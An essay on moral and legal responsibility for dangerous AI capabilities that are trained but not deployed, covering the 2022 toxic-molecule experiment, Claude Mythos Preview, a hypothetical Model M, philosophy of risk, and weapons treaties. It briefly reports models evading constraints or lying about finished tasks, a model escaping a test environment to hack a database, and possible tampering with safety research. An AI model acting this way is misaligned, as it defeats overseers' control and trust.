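# Moral and legal responsibility for dangerous capabilities that were built but never deployed

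## What it means to build a capability and not deploy it

People have long asked whether it is morally or legally wrong to make weapons, poisons or explosives without using them or giving them to anyone else. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence (AI), because companies train models that could do serious harm in the wrong hands and sometimes decide, after testing, not to release them. Training is the computation that produces a model by using data to adjust its weights, the numbers that make up the model. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model. A capability is something that people can get a model to do, whether or not anyone has asked for it yet.

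### The drug-discovery experiment of 2022

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug company in Raleigh, North Carolina, provides a small, well-documented case. In 2020 it was invited to speak at a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons about how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. The company owned a program that proposed new molecules and scored them, adding points for a predicted effect on a disease and subtracting points for predicted toxicity. For the talk, the chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, changed the program so that predicted toxicity raised the score. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that scored above the threshold they had set. Some were known chemical warfare agents, and others were new molecules that the program predicted to be even more toxic.

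Urbina and Ekins published the result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022, with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) confirmed that nobody made any of the molecules. The figure of 40,000 counts molecules that met a computer's scoring threshold, and nobody knows how many of the new ones would be poisonous or could exist as stable substances. According to the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a tool, and that ease is the hazard, whatever the particular molecules would do.

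The team did not report breaking any rule. They wrote that nobody in their field is trained to think about misuse and that machine-learning research does not require such training. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2022) similarly concluded from the paper that very little regulation applied and that the main check on the team was its own conscience. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Urbina and Ekins said they wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line merely by running the program, and so decided not to narrow down the results or test anything. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, thought their intuition was right and that the duty to stop began once the team could show that the threat was real.

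In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, slides from a later talk about the affair, Ekins himself told researchers to weigh benefits and risks before they start and to ask whether they should do the work at all. The slides also list the outside checks the team faced. The Spiez Laboratory approved the paper before submission, and the journal's editor and reviewers cut details that remained after the team had censored itself. These checks concerned only what the team could publish, not whether it should run the program, which it had done months earlier.

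### From planning to release

The drug company needed one night and a program it already had. A large general model, like those behind today's chatbots and software agents, takes far longer to build, and its maker could notice a danger and stop at several points along the way. Ramakrishnan describes most of this sequence in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* to work out where American injury law should apply.

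The first stage is planning, when a developer gathers data, chooses the model's general structure and secures computing power, usually from one of a few large cloud companies. Nothing dangerous exists yet, so any fault at this stage is a failure of foresight. The developer may pick data and training tasks without considering what skills they will produce, or may disregard what its last model could do. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026 it reported that one of them had reached that point. A developer who planned a stronger general model between those dates could hardly claim to be surprised if it had biological skill.

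Training starts with weights that are more or less random numbers. An algorithm feeds the model a piece of text, compares its guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the next guess slightly better. After a very large number of repetitions, the developer usually adds reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to a high score. The capability develops at this stage, and unwanted behaviour can too. Developers told the evaluation group METR about models that got round constraints or lied about having finished a task, and METR attributed such behaviour to what the training had rewarded.

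Training also produces more than one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a language model with unusual hacking ability, mentions snapshots saved during training and a "helpful only" version with no safeguards. A company that intends to release only a model with safeguards may still have one without them on its servers.

The risk in storing a model is theft by an employee, an outside hacker or a hostile state. The theft can be harder to notice than that of a canister of poison, which would be missing from the shelf and which the police might recover. A thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Anyone with the weights and modest technical skill can then fine-tune the safeguards away, so they offer little protection. A stored model can therefore still lead to harm, and Ramakrishnan argues that courts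 should treat the risk of careless storage as seriously as the risk of deliberate release.

Testers try to find the worst a model can do. They may miss it, since a little fine-tuning or added software can raise a model's performance well above what they saw. Testing can also cause harm directly, as in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and hacked another company's database.

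Internal use means that a developer uses its own unreleased model for work other than testing, mainly to speed up its AI research. The model then has real tasks and access to real systems, and staff may rely on its output. In its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the danger as a model using its access to tamper with the company's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research.

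That model's history illustrates the sequence of stages. Early signs during training suggested very strong general abilities, and Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour review before allowing wide internal use. That use began on February 24, 2026. Tests then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available and would give access only to selected partners, for defensive security work.

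Release means making a model available outside the organisation that trained it, so giving those partners access was already a narrow release. A developer can also offer a model to the public through a website while keeping the weights, or publish the weights, which is irreversible. Deployment covers both release and internal use. By that definition, Anthropic had deployed Claude Mythos Preview about six weeks before the public heard of it, whereas a model that its maker only stores and tests has not been deployed. Anthropic also said its written safety policy had not required it to hold the model back, so the decision rested on its own judgement, as in the drug company's case.

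### Why a capability is not a finished weapon

Someone who fills a shell with nerve gas wanted a weapon, knows what is in the shell, and has made something with hardly any other use. A developer who trains a general model may differ on each point.

A company may build a dangerous capability without meaning to. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks; its hacking ability grew out of training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. At the drug company, by contrast, Urbina and Ekins deliberately asked for toxicity, though they did so to give a warning. A rule based on intent would hold the small company responsible for a capability it built to warn people, but not the large one whose product turned out to be dangerous. Whether that is the right result depends on how much intent should count.

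The maker may also not know that the capability exists. Engineers can read the traditional software they write, but people largely cannot interpret a model's weights, which are a vast array of numbers. A developer learns what the model can do by testing it, and Ramakrishnan points out that people may discover the most effective ways to bring out a capability only after release. Ignorance is therefore a more plausible defence for a model's maker than for a weapon's maker, although a developer could deliberately stay ignorant by testing less.

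Finally, the harmful skill may be the same as the useful one. A model that finds flaws in software can help an engineer repair them or a thief exploit them. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a complete beginner learns enough to rob a digital wallet. That model has no separate skill for theft that the developer could have left out. In practice, developers mostly keep the skill and place controls around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two configurations. The version for general use has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

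Turning advice into a weapon also takes physical work. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that such programmes had repeatedly failed to achieve in practice what looked possible in theory. The security scholar Margaret Kosal wrote in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* that making a toxic compound and handling it safely takes sophisticated chemistry, engineering and materials, and more so when the compound is new. Both were discussing software that designs molecules. Their objection is weaker against a general model that can explain a procedure and help a beginner correct mistakes, which is the kind of help that OpenAI's June 2026 finding concerned. The objection still applies to equipment, materials and manual skill, which a language model does not supply.

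### Moral blame, criminal guilt, civil liability and regulatory duty

Suppose a man keeps forty litres of petrol in the cellar of a block of flats, and no fire ever starts. His neighbours may still blame him morally for risking their lives, since moral blame requires neither a court nor an injury. If he stored more fuel than fire regulations allow, he has also breached a regulatory duty, which is an obligation to a public authority that applies before any harm occurs. An inspector can order him to remove the petrol and perhaps fine him. He ordinarily has no civil liability yet, because his neighbours cannot claim compensation for burns they never suffered. Criminal guilt, for which the state may punish him, depends on whether a statute makes such storage a crime and on what he knew or intended.

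That last condition is the mental element, meaning what the law requires the accused to have intended, known or consciously risked. A woman who leaves a restaurant with someone else's umbrella commits theft if she knows it isn't hers and means to keep it, but not if she believes it is her own. For most serious crimes the prosecution must prove such a state of mind, which is difficult when nobody sought the capability.

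Strict liability does not depend on intention or carelessness. In many countries, a driver who exceeds the speed limit commits an offence even if the speedometer was faulty and the driver honestly trusted it. Civil courts apply the same idea to some especially dangerous activities, so whoever carries on the activity must pay for the damage it causes, however careful they were. Even under strict liability, someone must usually have been injured before anyone can sue for damages.

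The more common civil rule is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable injury to others. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is the only form of injury liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States at present, and that it can cover reckless internal use and poor protection against theft. A developer could therefore be sued over a model it never deployed if a thief copied the model and hurt someone with it, because the victim could claim that the developer guarded it badly. Before anyone is injured, regulatory duties are more likely to apply than the law of damages. Recent statutes in California and New York, for instance, require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

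Some of the four kinds of responsibility can therefore be present without the others, as they were in the drug company's case. Its scientists had moral doubts about their work, but nobody had been hurt and no regulator had required anything of them. The OECD's *AI System Generates 40,000 Potential Chemical Weapons in Hours* (2022) nevertheless records the experiment in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. People can evidently consider an event dangerous enough to record without holding anyone legally responsible for it.

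### Model M

An invented case lets us compare legal doctrines on the same facts. A company trains a large general language model, Model M, using 4.8 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Several laws set thresholds for this quantity, called training compute. Before training, the developers thought the model might acquire dangerous biological skill, but they did not seek it. Tests after training showed that Model M could seriously help someone make a pathogen. The company keeps the weights on its own servers and runs the model only in tests. It has not released the model or used it internally for anything else, and no one has been hurt.

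Model M is easier to defend than the 2022 experiment in one respect, because its makers never aimed at a harmful result. But it is harder to defend in another, because the company has kept a working model that could coach someone without a chemist's skill. Urbina and Ekins stopped when they saw what their program had produced, and turning their list of molecules into a weapon would still have taken a skilled chemist. The question of responsibility is also simpler for Model M than for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was used inside the company for weeks and then went to partners. Model M was never deployed, so any responsibility must come from building or keeping it.

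Training the model and keeping it were separate decisions, and the company knew more when it made the second. When it chose to train, it only suspected that the model might develop the dangerous capability. A prosecutor would have to show that consciously taking such a risk is enough for the crime in question, and a moral critic would want to know how likely the capability was and what the company did to avoid it. By the time the company chose to keep the model, it had test results and could no longer plead ignorance of the capability. From then on, it also had to answer for the quality of its locks, staff vetting and test environment.

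## Deciding whether making something dangerous is wrong before it harms anyone

The neighbours of the man who keeps petrol in his cellar think he has treated them badly, although nothing has burned. Most people would agree, but it is harder to say what he has done to them. If he has already harmed them, it is easy to justify stopping him. Otherwise, their complaint needs another basis, which may not apply to someone who builds a dangerous thing and locks it away, as the maker of Model M has done.

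### Does a risk wrong people if nothing happens?

In *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, Bowen (2022) imagines a woman who enters her sleeping housemate's room, plays one round of Russian roulette with the gun pointed at the housemate, and never does it again. The gun does not fire. Suppose the housemate never finds out. Philosophers call this a pure risk, because the injury does not happen and the person in danger does not know about the risk.

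Nearly everyone thinks the roulette player did something wrong. Bowen explains why it would be convenient to say that the player also did harm. John Stuart Mill held that society may restrict a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others, and many philosophers measure the strength of a right by the harm that follows from violating it. If risk were a harm, both ideas would apply to the roulette player unchanged.

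Civil courts, as the petrol example showed, usually require an injury before they hold anyone liable. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2023) cites several scholars for that rule, including Finkelstein (2003). Her paper, *Is Risk a Harm?*, nevertheless argues that exposure to a risk is itself a harm. According to Bowen, Finkelstein's argument starts from the idea that a person's life goes worse when she does not get what she wants. On this view, because people want to be free of danger, anyone who endangers them leaves them worse off, even if no injury follows.

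Stephen Perry (not the Perry who wrote with Adar) denied in *Risk, Harm, Interests, and Rights* that imposing a risk of physical harm is itself a harm. He objected that people can prefer almost anything, so someone might prefer the risky option, and then the risk would not harm that person. Bowen finds this unconvincing, since a theory about desires ought to give different answers for people who want different things.

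Bowen's own objection to the desire-based account is stronger. A man wants snow in the mountains so that he can ski, but when it snows, he never goes. The snow did him no good, because he wanted it only for the skiing. People likewise want to avoid danger because they want to avoid injury, so a danger that passes without injury has deprived them of nothing they wanted for its own sake. In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou still defends the desire-based account but acknowledges that it is widely unpopular.

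In *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012), Oberdiek gave a different reason, which he developed in the book *Imposing Risk* (2017). He argued that a trap on a path takes away the option of stepping there safely, even from someone who never walks that way. People need a range of worthwhile options to run their own lives, so each trap slightly reduces their autonomy, and enough traps would leave them none. The comparison suits dangerous objects that merely sit somewhere. But Oberdiek conceded in a note that a trap in a remote forest takes nothing from someone who lives and works in a city.

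A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, tested Oberdiek's account with two cases about a man sitting in a chair. In the first, someone aims a gun at him and intends to fire. In the second, a device will kill him if he moves. The device removes every option except sitting still, so Oberdiek's account implies that it is the more serious wrong. But if the man was going to sit there anyway, the gun seems worse. Bowen adds that playing roulette with a baby would be wrong even though a baby has no autonomous choices to lose.

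For someone who builds a device, it also matters when the wrong begins. In an example from the philosopher Thomas Rowe, Beth owns a lottery machine wired to a gun that will shoot Adam if ball 13 comes up. Rowe thought it unreasonable to say that Beth harms Adam before she turns the machine on, and he doubted that she harms him by turning it on if the ball never comes up. Stefánsson replied in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* that she harms him as soon as she presses the start button, provided that this creates a real chance that the gun will fire. By a real chance, he means one based on the best judgement anyone could make with all the relevant facts.

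So both of them focus on pressing the button rather than building the machine. But they assume that only Beth can press it. If she left the machine in a park where any passer-by could switch it on, Adam would be in some danger before she touched the button, and by Stefánsson's reasoning the harm would begin then.

Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, uses the term "Harm View" for the claim that imposing a pure risk is wrong because the risk itself does harm. Bowen rejects the Harm View but still condemns the roulette player. Bowen's position seems better because it explains the wrong done to the sleeper without inventing an injury. It also means that a person who builds something dangerous cannot answer every complaint by pointing out that nobody got hurt.

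### May blame depend on luck?

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) describes two friends, Hal and Peter, who drive home drunk on icy roads and lose control of their cars. Hal hits a tree, and Peter hits and kills a young girl. According to the paper, Hal could expect a $250 fine in Massachusetts and Peter could expect two and a half to fifteen years in prison, even though they drove equally badly and the difference in outcome was luck.

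Many people believe that we may judge someone morally only for what was under that person's control, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* calls the Control Principle. Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, began with Immanuel Kant's remark that a good will keeps its full worth even if it achieves nothing, and supposed that Kant would have said the same of a bad will. But Nagel argued that people do not judge this way. They think murder is worse than attempted murder, even if the only difference was that a bird flew into the bullet's path. He argued that this would be hard to correct, because luck also shapes people's characters and the situations they face, and discounting all of it would leave little to judge.

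The philosopher Bernard Williams, whose paper "Moral Luck" prompted Nagel's paper of the same name, described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels a kind of regret that no bystander can feel, and we would think less of him if he shrugged the death off. Williams concluded that what we cause matters to who we are, even when we could not help it. But his case supports apology and repair better than it supports blame. A company whose stolen model killed someone would owe the family more than a lucky competitor would, but that does not mean the company had guarded its model any worse.

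Cushman tested how ordinary people handle the problem. He recruited volunteers through a website and gave each eight short stories. In one, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. Cushman varied whether Jenny expected the heat to burn her partner's hand, whether she wanted it to, and whether it did. Separate groups of 160 people rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the act was, how much blame Jenny deserved, or how much punishment she deserved.

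The outcome explained only 3% of the variation in ratings of wrongness, but 22% for blame and 20% for punishment. What Jenny believed explained the most variation in every group, at 62% for wrongness, 50% for blame and 38% for punishment. People therefore blame someone who expects to do harm and fails somewhat less than someone who succeeds, but they judge the act almost as wrong.

In a further experiment, the partner let go of Jenny's metal in time but then picked up another hot piece and got burned anyway. People blamed Jenny markedly less than when nobody was burned, though she had done exactly the same thing. Cushman suggests that people look for the cause of an injury and partly excuse anyone who turns out not to have caused it. If that is right, a laboratory that guards a virus carelessly might attract less blame after an outbreak that started elsewhere than if no outbreak had occurred,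 though that would be a poor reason to excuse it.

Cushman's volunteers never saw the same story with both endings, so they could not notice that they were judging the same conduct differently. In *No luck for moral luck* (2019), Kneer and Machery gave 95 people one story with both endings. A mother leaves her two-year-old beside a full bath for five minutes to answer the telephone. In one version she comes back to find him drowned, and in the other he is still standing where she left him. 89% rated the two mothers' conduct equally wrong and 87% rated the mothers equally blameworthy, but only 64% gave them equal punishment.

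A second story, about a toymaker who does not test his paint for lead, gave similar results with 320 people. Of these, 89% thought the lucky and unlucky toymakers had acted equally wrongly, 83% blamed them equally, and 55% would punish them equally.

Kneer and Machery also found that people who see only one ending are harsher when it is bad partly because the bad ending makes the same behavior look riskier in hindsight. Among 566 readers who each saw one version of the bath story, those who read that the boy drowned put the chance of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% for the others. They were also more likely to think the mother should have foreseen it.

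The survey weakens Nagel's premise that people ordinarily treat the lucky and the unlucky differently, at least for wrongness and blame when they compare the cases side by side, but it cannot settle whether luck ought to matter. Punishment is the exception. In *Mental states*, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) reviewed the later research and concluded that a bad outcome can raise punishment directly, regardless of how careless people think the person was. All these volunteers judged short invented stories, mostly about a single careless or malicious act, rather than years of careful or careless storage. Still, the hindsight effect should worry anyone who judges a dangerous object before an accident, because if a drowning makes the risk look larger, a year without an accident may make it look smaller than it was.

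### Has the maker let go of the risk?

In *Crime and Culpability* (2009), the legal philosophers Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan accept that luck makes no difference to what people deserve, so the results of an act do not affect blame. They argue that a person deserves blame only if she unleashes a risk to others without good enough reasons, believing she can no longer control it by her own reason and will.

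Suppose a woman plans to poison her brother. She buys the poison on Monday, reads about doses on Tuesday, and stirs it into his tea on Wednesday. Until she hands him the cup, she can stop just by changing her mind. Once he has it, she might still shout a warning or knock it from his hand, but she can no longer be sure of saving him. Alexander and Ferzan hold that she becomes culpable when she lets go of the cup, and that she is equally culpable whether or not he drinks.

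A woman who has bought poison can still change her mind, and this counts heavily against punishing preparation. To punish her now is to blame her for a choice she may never make. Intentions are also easy to abandon and hard to prove. The usual reply is that the police cannot wait until she poisons someone. But they can take away the poison without holding that she already deserves a poisoner's punishment, and Alexander and Ferzan's argument concerns desert. A stronger reply is that a person who prepares may know she is likely to lose her temper or her nerve. If she drinks heavily while carrying the poison, she is dangerous because what she decides now does not fully control what she does later.

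A stored model seems at first to fall on the safe side of their line, because its maker can decide each day not to release it. If release were the only way the model could do harm, the maker would still have full control over whether it did.

A dangerous model can be stolen or get out of a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, without its maker deciding to release it. The maker can lower the risk by buying better locks, vetting its staff and disconnecting the servers, but the risk that remains does not depend on its good intentions. A maker that keeps the model because it is confident of containing it may be right, but it has already accepted the chance that containment will fail. It has thus already exposed others to part of the risk, while still controlling the rest. Deleting the weights ends the danger only if no copy has already left.

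Alexander and Ferzan do not think that inadvertent negligence deserves blame, because a person who never notices a danger has not chosen to risk it. Awkwardly, their test would clear a developer who had honestly never considered theft, but might not clear one who studied the problem and accepted a small remaining chance of it. This result shows why many people would want to blame carelessness as well as conscious risk-taking. A large AI company would be hard to believe if it said it had never considered theft, because the security risks are publicly known.

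### Does intention matter if nobody plans to use the thing?

People who design weapons often hope that nobody will ever use them. In *Designed to Kill* (2012), the philosopher John Forge argues that this hope does not excuse the designers. He holds that harming people, or giving others the means to do so, is wrong unless something justifies it. A designer cannot show that the harm she makes possible will be justified, even if she is defending her country in a just war, because the design will outlast the war, other people can copy it, and she cannot know what causes it will serve. Mikhail Kalashnikov, for example, wanted his rifle to defend the Soviet Union, but armies, militias and criminals around the world have since carried it. Forge concludes that the designer should not do the work.

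The main defence of weapons research is that weapons protect people, often without anyone using them. Forge replies that a weapon deters an enemy only because it can harm him, and that the same weapon can help an aggressor. Both points are true, but they don't show that refusing to design weapons is safer. If an aggressor already has the weapon, a designer who refuses may leave innocent people defenceless, and she is as uncertain about the future as a designer who agrees. Forge's argument is strongest where a design is new, easy to copy and hard to defend against. Governments have banned the development of some such weapons by treaty.

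The designer can also point out that someone else must choose to use the design to cause harm. Lawyers and philosophers have long treated another person's free and deliberate choice as a reason to shift responsibility to that person. If a burglar steals a cook's knife and stabs someone, people blame the burglar and not the cook. But the cook shares the blame if he hands the knife to a guest who has just threatened to kill his wife. The guest chooses just as freely as the burglar, but the cook could have foreseen the stabbing and easily prevented it. A later user's choice therefore reduces the maker's share of the blame most when the misuse was hard to foresee and the maker had taken precautions, and little when the maker knew that thieves wanted the thing and left it unguarded.

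Sometimes the owner does plan to use a weapon, but only if something happens that he is trying to prevent. Gregory Kavka examined this in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), with nuclear retaliation as his main example. Suppose a country can prevent a terrible attack only by sincerely intending to strike back. Striking back would be wrong, because it would kill vast numbers of innocent people for no benefit. Many people accept that it is wrong to intend an act one knows would be wrong, so forming the intention seems wrong too. Yet the intention may save millions of lives, and if it prevents the attack, nobody will act on it.

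Kavka concluded that the principle about wrongful intentions fails when someone forms a conditional intention solely to prevent the situation in which he would carry it out. John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez rejected such reasoning in a 1987 book on nuclear deterrence, arguing that a person who sincerely intends to kill innocent people if attacked has already set his will on murder. Their objection has force against the person who forms the intention, but it does not remove the difficulty for a government that would allow the attack if it gave up the threat.

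Kavka's exception is also narrow. A company might keep a dangerous model and plan to release it if a competitor releases a similar one. If the plan is secret, it cannot deter the competitor, and its purpose is to avoid losing customers. The company then has a conditional intention to do something dangerous, and Kavka's exception does not excuse it. A company that merely stores a model, without such a plan, intends no harm under any condition, so any objection to it must rest on the risk.

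### How the chance, the harm and the benefit change the answer

Suppose that a company has a 2% chance each year of losing control of a stored model, through theft or escape. It then has a 98% chance of getting through one year safely. If the chance is the same every year and one year does not affect the next, its chance of getting through three years is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 94.1%. The chance of at least one loss is

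1 − 0.98³ = 0.059, or 5.9%.

After ten years, the cumulative risk would be 18.3%. A risk that is small in any one year can become substantial over the time a model is stored, so whoever keeps the model needs a continuing reason to do so.

Most losses might harm nobody. If one in a hundred leads to an attack that kills 10,000 people, the expected number of deaths over three years is 0.059 × 0.01 × 10,000, or 5.9. This is an average over many imagined companies in the same position, and any one of them will probably kill nobody. We can compare this with the number of lives the company expects to save by keeping the model, perhaps because researchers use it to develop better safeguards. All the figures in the table are invented.

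| Case | Chance of loss over three years | Deaths if an attack follows | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved by keeping it | Lower expected loss of life |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2% yearly chance | 5.9% | 10,000 | 5.9 | 4 | Delete |
| 0.2% yearly chance | 0.6% | 10,000 | 0.6 | 4 | Keep |
| 0.2% yearly chance, deadlier attack | 0.6% | 1,000,000 | 60 | 4 | Delete |
| 2% yearly chance, more useful research | 5.9% | 10,000 | 5.9 | 20 | Keep |

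Better security or a larger benefit would make it acceptable to keep the model, but keeping it can still be wrong despite good security if an attack could kill enough people. The benefit includes only what the world would lose if the company deleted the weights. If researchers could learn the same things from the test records or from a less dangerous model, keeping this one saves no additional lives.

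Nobody has reliable figures for events this rare, and a company that cannot tell whether its yearly chance is 2% or 0.2% does not know which row applies to it. The whole method is also open to a moral objection, because the people who might die are not necessarily those who gain, and they have not agreed to the exchange. Someone who believes that people have a right not to face serious danger for others' benefit will want far more than a small expected net gain in lives. That person still needs to know roughly how large the danger is, since a right against every slight risk would forbid driving.

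### The moral verdict on Model M

If Finkelstein is right, the company has very slightly harmed everyone who might be within reach of a pathogen made with Model M and would rather not be. On Oberdiek's account, it has probably harmed nobody yet, because a model on a guarded server, like the trap in the forest, closes off no one's options, although a thief could copy the model and bring it into the city. Stephen Perry would also find no harm, but he argued that the risk a person imposes depends on what someone in that position ought to have known. Model M's maker therefore could not have reduced the risk it imposed by refusing to test the model.

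A second company might train the same model and guard it equally well, but lose it to thieves who use it to kill people. Under the Control Principle, the two companies deserve the same blame, because Model M was stored no more safely than the stolen model. Most of Kneer and Machery's participants would probably agree, though many of them would punish the second company more. Williams would expect the second company's managers to feel a kind of regret that Model M's makers would not.

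Alexander and Ferzan's test applies separately to training the model and to keeping its weights. Training was not culpable just because the company might later have chosen to release the model. It was culpable if the company knew it could not guard the model and had no sufficient reason to train it. Keeping the weights is culpable if the company recognises a real chance of theft or escape that its reasons for keeping them do not justify.

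Forge's main argument fits Model M badly because nobody designed the model to harm people. But his warning about designs that outlive their makers' purposes applies to any file that a thief can copy. Kavka's puzzle arises only if the company plans to release the model under some condition. Judged by expected harm, training the model looks better than keeping it, because the dangerous skill was only a possibility at that stage. If the company had put the chance of that skill at 30%, the 5.9 expected deaths in the table's first row would have fallen to about 1.8, which the company could have weighed against everything useful that a general model might do.

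The moral case against training Model M is therefore fairly weak, if the company had prepared secure storage and a sound test environment before it began. The case against keeping the model could be strong, because the company now knows what it can do, the chance of loss grows every year, and deletion would end most of the danger. To justify keeping it, the company needs to name something valuable that it can learn only from these weights and show that its security is good enough for the harm they could do.

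## What weapons law forbids at the stage of making

Governments at first banned only the use of poison gas and germs in war, and they took almost fifty years to extend the ban on germs to development. They justified the extension mainly by the risk of later use, which is also the main objection to keeping Model M.

### How the ban moved from use to development

In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, governments condemned "the use in war of asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and extended the ban to bacteriological warfare. They remained free to develop, produce and stockpile both kinds of weapon (Zanders, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, 2025). They had to observe the ban only toward one another, and many reserved the right to retaliate with gas if attacked with it. President Roosevelt, whose country had not yet joined, took a similar position in 1943, promising that the United States would use such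 weapons only if its enemies did so first (U.S. Department of State, *Geneva Protocol*). A government needs a stock of gas to retaliate with it, so a rule that allows retaliation gives every government a reason to keep making the weapon.

Officials had already discussed a ban on making gas in 1920, when the military advisers to the League of Nations concluded that limits on peacetime production would not prevent wartime use and that banning laboratory research was out of the question. According to Zanders, the French delegate René Viviani argued that nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture. But he thought this would be even harder than preventing the manufacture of guns, because of the gases' ingredients. Many of the poisons also had commercial uses. The victors of the First World War had nevertheless forbidden Germany to manufacture poison gas, though they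 had not accepted such a ban for themselves.

In July 1969 Britain proposed a treaty that would cover the making of biological weapons. Fred Mulley, the disarmament minister, told the House of Commons that Britain did so partly because the Geneva Protocol "does not ban the manufacture and possession of the weapons" (Hansard, 1969). That November President Nixon unconditionally renounced biological warfare and confined the American programme to defence.

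The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. Its parties undertake "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" the weapons it covers. The list omits use because the Protocol already dealt with it. According to the preamble, the parties went further because they wanted "to exclude completely the possibility" that anyone would use germs as weapons, and believed that "no effort should be spared to minimize this risk". On this reasoning, the existence of such weapons is itself a danger, so a state that makes one breaks the treaty even if it never uses it.

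A ban on chemical weapons took another twenty years. The history published with the treaty text in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* weapons explains the delay. Armies had used gas in modern war, and many states kept it to deter others and would not give it up without reliable assurance that their rivals had done the same. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provided that assurance through inspections. Its parties promise never to "develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile or retain chemical weapons", use them, or make military preparations to use them.

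Neither convention forbids research as such. British drafts of 1969 and 1970 would have barred research aimed at producing biological weapons, but the negotiators dropped the word "research". *The UK and Why 'Research' Was Dropped* (Walker, 2012) examines that decision. *Lecture No 8* (University of Bradford, 2024) cites the disarmament scholar Nicholas Sims, who suggested restoring the British wording because research and development are so closely related that a ban on one requires limits on the other. Research and development are even harder to separate in AI. A biologist can study how a toxin works without making a weapon, but a developer who trains a model to find out what it can do has built a working model.

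### The general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a banned weapon by its purpose and quantity, a rule known as the general purpose criterion. Its negotiators could not ban every substance that kills, because farms, hospitals and factories need many of them. A list of banned substances would also go out of date whenever a chemist invented a new one. The text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) counts toxic chemicals as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the exception applies only as long as their types and quantities fit those purposes.

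Chlorine shows how the rule works. Suppose a town of 50,000 people uses 10 million litres of water a day, and its waterworks adds two milligrams of chlorine to each litre. The waterworks then needs 20 kilograms of chlorine a day.

1. An inspector first asks whether the substance is toxic. Chlorine can kill people through its chemical action on the body, so it is.
2. The next question is what the holder intends to do with it. Disinfecting water is a peaceful purpose. The convention also permits protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that do not depend on poisoning anyone.
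3. The inspector then compares the stock with the purpose. A stock of 1.2 tonnes would last two months, which is easy to explain. A stock of 60 tonnes would last more than eight years, so the manager's statement that it is all for the town's water would no longer be enough.

Even a small quantity of a chemical can be a weapon. If an army takes a single 50-kilogram cylinder of chlorine from a waterworks to drop on a village, it becomes a chemical weapon as soon as the army intends that use, although its contents have not changed. In 2014, the OPCW confirmed the use of chlorine gas as a weapon in three Syrian villages, according to Wikipedia's *Geneva Protocol* article.

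The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, set out what inspectors monitor but do not define what is banned. Chlorine is not on them. For biological weapons, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, similarly recommended listing some examples to show the range and advised against trying to list every possible agent. Because the convention's ban does not depend on a list, it already covers the molecules that Urbina and Ekins's program proposed in 2022, if anyone makes one to poison people. Their list was not itself a chemical weapon, because nobody had made the chemicals and the two scientists wanted to give a warning.

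The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. This criterion does not mention intention, so a state must be able to justify what it holds, and a sincere belief in its good intentions is not enough.

### Nuclear weapons and the duty to review new ones

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them. The treaty allows the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 to keep theirs, so it does not treat making a nuclear weapon as wrong for everybody. The ban also covers "other nuclear explosive devices". Some engineers in the 1960s hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, but the negotiators made no exception for peaceful purposes because a device that can dig a harbour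 can also destroy a city.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not define "manufacture". William Foster, who led the US arms-control agency, told senators in 1968 that the term would cover building a prototype or producing parts useful only in a nuclear explosive. He said it would not cover enriching uranium for a peaceful programme if international inspectors could monitor the work. By Foster's account, a state can lawfully come close to having a bomb if its purpose is peaceful and it accepts inspection.

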